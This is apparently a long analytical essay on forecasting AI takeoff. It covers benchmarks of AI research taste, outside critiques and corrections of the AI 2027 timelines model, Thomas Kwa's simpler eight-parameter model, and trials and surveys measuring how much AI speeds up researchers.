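Kwa wrote that someone really needed to run experiments on research taste, and in 2026 several groups did. The results most relevant to takeoff come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested 20 AI models on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The tested model could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and up to 120 hours of real time.

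Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field first. The experts had the same budgets and directed the same coding AI. On each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by savings in compute. A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to reach the score the expert reached in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert.

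Until December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5). But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can be accurate because progress on a task slows as the attempt goes on. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on small improvements, a slightly better model may reach the expert's final score in half the time. Its multiplier is then 2, although its own final score is barely higher. For a company short of chips, the compute saved is the more relevant measure. But it covers only results that a human expert could also reach, and a takeoff requires results beyond those.

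Several checks make the main result more convincing. Separating the researcher from the coder might have handicapped the models, but Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote its own code. A program checked every submission for cheating and found none in the leading models' official submissions. The models would probably also have done better with the same budget as the humans. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, though the interval for the multiplier's gain includes zero.

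Every proposal in these tasks gets a clear score within minutes, which makes the tasks easier than real research in one important way. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in a messier version of four tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. The human experts had worked with the scores visible, so this doesn't show that people would do better under the same conditions. Both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, which suggests that the multiplier might grow at a similar rate in messier settings even if it is lower. Four tasks are too few to be sure of either the rate or the level.

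Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions. It found none with a component that was new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined published methods. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, though 8% of them made a structural change to a known method, which recent models also do. A 40-hour budget on one chip favors sensible combinations of known methods, so the test gives little information about whether AI could make the kind of scientific advance that some forecasters think lies between an automated coder and a SAR.

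Models are improving more slowly at predicting the results of experiments, a skill that good research taste should require. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. The strongest humans also handled noise better. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely repeated an experiment.

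Jaffe and Sherburn work at P-Zero Research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project had already made small changes to its taste parameters because of preliminary results from an unpublished P-Zero evaluation, in which Opus 5 roughly matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. That evaluation was almost certainly TasteVal, so the parameter changes and TasteVal should not count as separate evidence.

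### Tests of choosing what to work on

Models look much less capable on other tests. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. An AI wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score and a confident judge. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from chance.

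With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it must have got only about four of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happens because models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question when both answer the same one. That looks more like a correctable bias than a deep lack of judgement.

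The test also limited both the researchers and the model. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used little computation and couldn't search the web. The answers counted as correct are a few researchers' considered opinions about work that nobody has done. Before their discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement with each other was only 53%.

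*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger but different standard. It gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what human researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This is a fair test of whether AI thinks like a research community, but it is less suited to testing taste, because a model with better ideas than the community's would also score badly.

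TasteVal and these tests seem to conflict mainly because they measure different skills. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), an earlier attempt to measure research taste, divides it into *strategic taste* (choosing a problem) and *tactical taste* (choosing how to attack it). TasteVal measures tactical taste. It supplies the problem, and the model can learn from one experiment before proposing the next. *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* come closer to measuring strategic taste and give the model no results to learn from. They also compare the model's choices with human choices, so it can at best agree with the humans, whereas it can beat them on TasteVal, which uses the results of experiments.

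Developers will probably find tactical taste easier to train than strategic taste, because an experiment with a score can serve as a training task and strategic choices rarely come with a score. This fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's original reason for expecting AI to master coding before research judgement, except that the boundary now seems to fall between tactical and strategic judgement.

### Putting the measurements into the model

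Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their trend would mean for the AI Futures Model. To relate increases in taste to increases in general ability, they expressed the trend in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score built from many benchmarks. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points.

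Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Jaffe and Sherburn's raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and the probability of ASI before 2030 from 46% to 69%. It also moves the median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast.

They also added their trend to an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues (2026) of when AI could keep improving its own algorithms without help. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that AI's contribution to research was growing too slowly for this, but they had left out research taste. With TasteVal's trend included, progress sustains itself under most of the model's assumptions, provided that AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If humans still receive a third of the research budget, progress sustains itself only in the upper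 half of the model's range for the value of better researchers, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

Both calculations improve on earlier forecasts by using measured growth in taste instead of judgement. But the result for the AI Futures Model depends on assuming that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast. *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* can't test this because they don't yet have a trend, but the low scores on them are a reason to doubt it. If taste as a whole improved only half as fast as tactical taste does on TasteVal, it would double every 9.2 ECI points. That is slower than Kokotajlo had assumed, so the same measurements would be a reason to lower the 51%.

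## Testing which assumptions decide the answer

In a model with a dozen guessed inputs, two or three usually determine most of the answer. Anyone with the code can find out which by changing one input at a time, running the model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past, comparing the code with the write-up, and trying a simpler structure. Outsiders ran many of these checks on *AI 2027* in 2025, and the errors they found moved its dates by more than two years.

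They concentrated on the companion model that forecasts when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive, and therefore when takeoff will start. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents a simple version that extends METR's time horizon trend and a more complicated one that starts from a benchmark. With Lifland's inputs, the simple version gave a median SC date of August 2027.

### Extending the time horizon

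The simple version starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time in early 2025. Each forecaster then chose the horizon that an SC would need on METR's kind of task. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, while Lifland chose ten years, largely because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work of the same length.

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed the first would take 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the 3.5 months it had measured since 2024. If every doubling took 4.5 months, all 16 would take just over six years. Lifland gave this case a probability of 45%. He gave another 45% to faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth, with each doubling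 taking 10% more.

The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than they have released. Finally, it shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

The faster curve has an unusual property. If the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction a, then n doublings take

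T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) ÷ a

The total never exceeds T ÷ a, however large n gets. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the limit is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The table applies this formula to Lifland's central inputs, changing one input at a time and leaving out any speedup from AI.

| Input changed | Time to reach the required horizon |
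|---|---|
| None | 37 months |
| Required horizon of a month and a half | 29 months |
| Required horizon of 1,200 years (the top of Lifland's range) | 41 months |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 21 months |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 74 months |
| Each doubling 15% shorter than the last | 28 months |
| Each doubling 5% shorter | 51 months |
| All doublings equally long | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 168 months |

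Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the required horizon by a factor of 80, but on the faster curve this changes the answer by only eight months. If all doublings were equally long, it would change the answer by more than two years. The rate at which the doublings shorten matters far more, but the original model fixed it at 10% whenever it used this curve.

### The nanosecond test

In the most thorough critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out that the starting horizon hardly matters either. A Reddit user had rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for an SC was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035. On the faster curve alone, the 36 extra doublings add just eight months.

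In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that how hard it is to double the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is, rather than on the date. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be much further back on the same curve, where doublings are slower, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. With that change, the AI would need about 160 years to reach a 15-minute horizon.

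This answers the nanosecond test well, but it doesn't justify the 10%, which still determines when the horizon becomes infinite. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

### Reasons for the faster curve

Lifland and Jurkovic's original reasons for expecting doublings to get shorter were weak. The first was that METR had measured faster growth since 2024, but titotal noted that a one-off gain from training AI to work as an agent would look the same over such a short period. Lifland and Jurkovic also suggested that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, because there are far fewer tutorials and worked examples for long projects.

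In a footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic used evidence of slower progress to support the faster curve. They wrote that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. But if the delays used to be longer, the older models were finished earlier than their release dates suggest, so real progress was slower than it looks on the graph. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi sided with titotal on this point but defended the forecast on many others.

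The best argument for the curve is that the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential if AI ever becomes better than people at coding tasks of every length. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon. titotal found infinite horizons implausible, since a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how hard it is, so an AI only has to succeed at whatever people can do.

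On that definition the argument is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend or how sharply. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI overtakes people at everything. Lifland tried to check the shape by first estimating how hard various doublings would be, then working out what those estimates implied. They suggested the curve bends too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He expects a substantial bend only once tasks take weeks or months.

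Lifland nevertheless concluded that he should have given the faster curve a probability above 45%, while titotal saw no justification for even 40%. In the successor model, the median reduction per doubling is 8%.

### Running the model backwards

The model also includes a progress multiplier for the period before the SC arrives. Lifland put it at about 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 at the SC. Between those points, the code multiplied it by the same factor for each equal step of progress.

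titotal ran this backwards. The multiplier soon fell below 1, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down in 2022. The model also implied that overall AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. But Jurkovic had estimated that the AI tools of 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, so that the multiplier could never fall below it. Halfway to an SC, the two versions give

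- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The code therefore had AI speeding up research much too early. Fixing this alone moved the median SC date back by nine months.

With the bug fixed, the past multipliers roughly match what six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, guessed for earlier AI models. This checks the model against the forecasters' beliefs, since nobody had measured the multiplier in those years. The fix also made the faster curve fit METR's older data better and the exponential curve fit it worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the good fit mostly to luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. They write that they would have found the bug if they had done so.

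### Comparing the code with the write-up

Lifland put more trust in the model's more complicated version. It starts from the point when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and then adds time for further obstacles, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback.

The write-up shows a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores that reaches the required score in 2026. titotal found that the simulation never uses this curve and instead uses date ranges that the forecasters chose. Lifland's range runs from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first accused the forecasters of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then withdrew the accusation because a table listed them. Still, a reader could easily have thought that the fitted curve produced the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from the next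 model.

The forecasters rejected titotal's complaint that they had guessed the highest possible RE-Bench score. They were right to set it themselves rather than fit it to the data. When titotal fitted it, the curve levelled off at about 0.5, although METR's own reference solutions score 1.0.

A widely shared graph had a worse problem, because neither version of the model had produced the curve it showed alongside METR's data. Lifland had drawn the curve as a rough illustration in which each doubling was supposed to be 15% shorter than the last, and a separate bug kept it from following even that rule. Scott Alexander called the curve *AI 2027*'s prediction, as one of its co-authors, and he and Kokotajlo cited new AI models as evidence for it.

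Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised. They added that the curve they had drawn was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new results would have looked like stronger support if they had drawn the right one. They may be right, but the model didn't produce the curve they drew, so comparing results with that curve doesn't test the model.

### Other curves through the same points

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. They fit almost equally well. By 2030 one has reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal went on to draw six possible futures, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them.

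| Assumption | Horizon reaches a month and a half | Horizon reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* faster curve, with speedups from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently and never reaches infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
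| Progress stops at about ten hours | Never | Never |

The last row has become hard to defend because METR found faster progress at Anthropic in 2026. But the data available in 2025 couldn't rule out any of the six. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog.

titotal thinks that 11 data points can't support a model with six or more parameters, and that a complicated model makes it easy to build in the answer one wants without anyone noticing. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that if they left out a factor such as AI's help with research, they would have to adjust for it by intuition afterwards, and nobody could inspect that adjustment.

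### The case for a "least bad" model

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for their corrections. These corrections, along with a few fixes Lifland and Kokotajlo made themselves, moved the simple version's median SC date from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters still considered their model the least bad one available. They argued that people can't avoid making decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, and that someone who starts law school without thinking about it has in effect assumed it is far away. They would rather combine intuition with a flawed model than rely on intuition alone.

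titotal wants a model to have either strong theoretical support or a good record on existing data before anyone bases life decisions on it, and recommends plans that would hold up however AI develops. Lifland mostly agrees with that advice, but thinks it is hard to follow without some idea of how likely the various outcomes are.

One commenter on titotal's post objected that a bad model can be worse than none. They cited Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and a paper on public debt that helped to justify austerity in Europe before critics found a spreadsheet error. Another commenter, Gregory Lewis, preferred to use many different models and give this one very little weight. Zvi thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics, but agreed that the inputs needed more uncertainty in both directions.

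Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that publishing the model with its code was useful, because it let outsiders find errors that shifted the forecast by more than two years. Their defence of how they presented the model is weaker, because almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, long before the disclaimer about intuition appeared in December.

### Which objections apply to takeoff

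titotal examined only the model that dates the SC. The takeoff forecast doesn't use time horizons, so some of the objections apply to it and others don't.

| Objection to the timelines model | Does it apply to the takeoff forecast? |
|---|---|
| The end date hardly depends on the distance to be covered | Yes, more strongly |
| Important inputs have no uncertainty | Yes, the progress multipliers |
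| Little testing against past data | Yes, and there are no past takeoffs to test against |
| The interpolation bug | Hardly |
| Diminishing returns left out | No, the human-only times include them |
| Doubtful horizon data, RE-Bench dates and the misleading graph | Only through the assumed start in March 2027 |

The first row follows from the mathematics. The takeoff forecast's doubling ratio is about 0.7, so each doubling of the multiplier takes about 30% less time than the last, compared with the 10% that titotal criticised. If that ratio stayed constant, infinitely many doublings would take only 3.3 times as long as the first. Raising the multiplier required for artificial superintelligence (ASI) from 2,000 to 20,000 would then lengthen takeoff by about 3%. The median takeoff is therefore much more sensitive to the ratio than to the multiplier required for ASI.

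The interpolation bug has little effect because subtracting 1 greatly changes a multiplier of 1.1 but not one of 5. If the takeoff code has the same bug, correcting it would add about three days to the time between the SC and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

### Criticism of the takeoff forecast itself

In *When Decades Become Days*, a 2025 post on the blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman considers what would have to happen for AI to make research 2,500 times faster, roughly the multiplier for ASI. For example, the AI might choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the compute. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the forecast depends on something like all four.

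Newman also doubts that AI would become good at everything at roughly the same time. AI models beat the average radiologist at many kinds of image analysis long before they could do a radiologist's job. Lifland answers that large coding projects already require vaguer skills, such as noticing that an approach isn't working, so an AI that masters such projects will have learned much of what other work needs.

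Another objection is that the forecast leaves no time to learn from the real world. Waymo has spent many years improving its self-driving cars by watching them on real roads. When it rented a car park in San Francisco, the cars kept the neighbours awake by honking at one another, which no one had foreseen. The takeoff forecast gives a median of two months for the last gap, from the superintelligent AI researcher to ASI. If ASI needed even one six-month trial in real companies or hospitals, which a better researcher couldn't shorten, that gap would be at least three times as long as the median.

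This is a serious problem for the last gap, where AI has to become superhuman at everything from biology to business. It matters less for the earlier gaps, since an AI company can test AI research in its own data centres.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman had made the more technical argument that the forecast is a chain of intuitive estimates, each depending on the one before, so the result deserves much less confidence than any single estimate. Newman also expected some research activities to resist automation, which by Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup. In an example from the comment thread *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, AI is superhuman at 190 research activities but little help with another ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can become at most 100 times faster.

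Newman later withdrew that objection in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, after Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the milestones refer to an AI's weakest relevant skill. By definition, a SAR is at least as good as the best humans at whatever would otherwise hold research back, so an AI that still struggles with ten activities isn't a SAR yet.

But if a SAR must be excellent at every part of AI research, people working alone will probably need longer to build one, so the guess of four human-only years may be too low. Lifland told Newman that he hadn't put much effort into defining which activities count, and that he was inclined to leave out data collection. Newman knew of no complete public list of what goes into making a new model, so the guess was hard to check.

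Finally, Newman argued that complicated projects nearly always take longer than planned. Kokotajlo accepted that this might bias the forecast. Lifland replied that he had erred in the opposite direction, because his median date for human-level AI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years. Newman conceded that this record counts against assuming delays.

### The forecasters' own audit

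In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared its new model with its old one. With Lifland's median inputs, the simple version of the old model gave a superhuman coder (SC) date of January 2027 on a faster-than-exponential curve and September 2028 on an exponential one. The new model gave December 2031, about five years later than the first date and 3.25 years later than the second. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference because the new model's median inputs also include a faster-than-exponential curve.

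| Change | Delay to the SC |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | About 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI before the SC (diminishing returns, and a lower curve between today's multiplier and the SC's) | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Compute for experiments added as an input | About 1 year |

New data account for very little of this. About 0.6 years of the five came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs implied. Most of the rest came from the forecasters rethinking how research works, which they could have done in April without new evidence.

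The largest item combines two errors in the same direction. The forecast ignored diminishing returns, and when Lifland first corrected for them in May 2025, at Johnson's suggestion, the median moved 13 months later. The forecast also had AI speed up research too early. Only about half of this second error came from the bug, so fixing the code alone would not have fully corrected it.

The corrections don't guarantee a more accurate date, because a model's errors can partly cancel out. By autumn 2026, progress was running ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but the old model still contained mistakes.

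The rebuilt model also kept the assumption that the horizon grows faster than exponentially, which titotal had singled out. When Kokotajlo switched the new model to exponential growth, his date for an automated coder (AC) became five years later, 2034. When he also assumed that the horizon doubled every four months, as it had recently, the date was 2030.

### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a model with eight, which took about 15 hours to build and write up. Kwa's main complaint about the larger model was its sensitivity to how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing this assumption alone can move the forecast for the AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this rate precisely, so the simpler model doesn't use them.

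It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, and the efficiency of AI software, S. Software improves at the rate

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour and C is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half of them, each remaining task gets twice as much human attention. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. The automated share rises with effective compute, C × S:

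f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. Across Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 99% automation takes a 1,000-fold to 240-million-fold increase in effective compute. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, Kwa's estimate for early 2026, this increase would take about 2.7 to 7.5 years.

The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Slower automation (a lower v) and a faster rise in the difficulty of finding new ideas (a higher β) delay it most. The relative importance of labour and compute hardly affects the date, because both are growing quickly. Kwa finds that the date falls after 2036 only if automation is slow and ideas also quickly become harder to find. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or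 people deliberately slow it down.

With so few parameters, a reader can see within minutes which ones matter and argue about those. Companies can also estimate the automated share more directly than they can decide what a ten-year time horizon means. For instance, they can ask staff how much AI speeds up their work or run controlled trials.

But some of the model's stability comes from leaving out disputed questions. Kwa deliberately rules out full automation and faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon, so the model has no parameter for such growth. These choices are cautious, but they don't reduce the underlying uncertainty. The inputs are also educated guesses, drawn partly from other forecasters' models, so the similar dates only weakly confirm the AI Futures Model. Nor can anyone test the model properly on the years before 2025, because AI was doing too little of the research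 then.

The simpler, eight-parameter model's biggest omission is research taste, which it doesn't treat as a separate skill. Kwa therefore uses the model only to estimate when research will be automated, not how long takeoff would last. Kwa notes that if superhuman taste made research many times more efficient, progress after that point could be much faster than the model implies.

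## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers now

A takeoff forecast has to start from how much AI helps today. People have tried to measure this by timing developers with and without AI, asking staff how much more they get done, and counting the code they write. For the AI tools of late 2025 and early 2026, the estimates range from 1.04 times to 4 times.

### Timing developers with and without AI

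METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task before starting it. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. Because the assignment was random, any difference in average time beyond random variation was due to the AI.

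Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown that METR measured is now out of date. The developers were using models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and many had little experience of working with AI. But they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, which is still the main reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

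METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). These are speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. Both intervals are consistent with no effect.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its trial measured, because developers withheld the work that AI helps with most. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

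One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks, which each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two tasks like the ones avoided. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 19.2 hours with AI, a speedup of 2.9 times. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial will show a speedup of 1.05 times.

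The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this explanation in METR's data. The speedup was 6% across all tasks but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can tell in advance where AI will help, the tasks they held back probably had larger speedups than the ones they submitted, though the data can't show how much larger.

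Timing tasks also became harder because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls this kind of trial unreliable for current AI.

Higher pay or shorter trials might persuade more people to work without AI. METR could also assign everyone the same tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the result would then depend on METR's choice of tasks. With any of these designs, METR would still learn little about AI companies unless those companies' researchers took part, using models that outsiders don't have.

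### Asking Anthropic's staff

Most of the public evidence about researchers at AI companies comes from Anthropic, which has repeatedly asked its staff how much its models help them.

| Date | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| February 2026, about Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| March 2026, about Claude Mythos Preview | 130 people in a Slack poll | Geometric mean 4 |
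| Autumn 2026, about internal models | Staff, informally | About 12 |

The first figure comes from The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, the next two from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and the figure of 12 from Cotra. Forecasters have also summarised the surveys up to April 2026 as a rise from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, which starts lower than the August survey's figure.

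The rows are hard to compare because the number of respondents fell from 132 to 16 and then rose to 130, and Todd thinks the answers came mostly from the heaviest users of AI. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a description of an earlier survey of "power users" in which the median was already 2 and the mean was over 3.

In a survey, the question matters as much as the sample. When Anthropic reported the fourfold figure, it published almost nothing about how it had asked the question, though it gave more details in a later document. Ryan Greenblatt complained about the initial lack of detail in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and listed several things that "uplift" could mean.

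| What staff might mean | What "4 times" would imply |
|---|---|
| Speed of all their work | AI is worth as much as having everyone think, code and hold meetings four times as fast |
| Number of staff | AI is worth as much as having four times as many similar people |
| Time for their current tasks | Last week's tasks would have taken four weeks without AI |
| Share of the work | AI does three-quarters of it |

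Takeoff models use the first meaning, which is the most demanding. Quadrupling the staff would help less than making everyone four times as fast, because more people would duplicate more work. Greenblatt's low-confidence estimate for spring 2026 was a speedup of about 1.55 times for all research and engineering work, and 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

Anthropic's other statements also make it hard to take the 4 literally. The company said that doubling its overall pace of progress would need an uplift roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40. Greenblatt calculates that an uplift of about 5 would be enough if the 4 had the first meaning. Either Anthropic's model of research is much more pessimistic than any published one, or its staff meant something weaker by the 4.

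### Faster work and more valuable work

The difference between speed and value can be large. In an example from METR, someone spends a tenth of the working week building a website with AI. If the website would have taken 30 times as long by hand, that week's work went 3.9 times as fast (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if nobody needed the website. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, 27% of the work staff did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done.

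Between February and April 2026, METR therefore surveyed 349 technical workers about both speed and value. Its questions included how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, and the median for speed was 3 times.

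Those answers may still be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so people with unusual views about AI may be overrepresented.

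### METR's review of the February survey

Anthropic also used its survey of 16 staff to argue, in its February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied mainly on their opinions because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. In May, METR explained why this was weak evidence in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

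The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance, which is far too high to support calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

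Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Following up only on the higher answers could only lower the number of participants who thought it did. One participant had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

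The survey's wording may have had the same effect. Its opening line said that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a particular danger level. The main question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this mostly on its own tests and on the public having used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. It also thought Anthropic was wrong to ask whether the model could replace a researcher, because an AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could speed up progress enormously without being able to replace one.

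For the next risk report, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Counting code

Counts of code don't depend on anyone's impressions. Compared with 2021–2024, Anthropic's average contributor merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. Kwa worked out what the eightfold figure would imply for research.

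The calculation starts with a standard formula from economics, in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes that AI helps only with code. In this formula, researchers keep dividing their time as before, so they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work. Research output then grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

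The formula assumes that extra code can make up moderately well for a shortage of other work. Kwa also tried higher and lower values of σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work.

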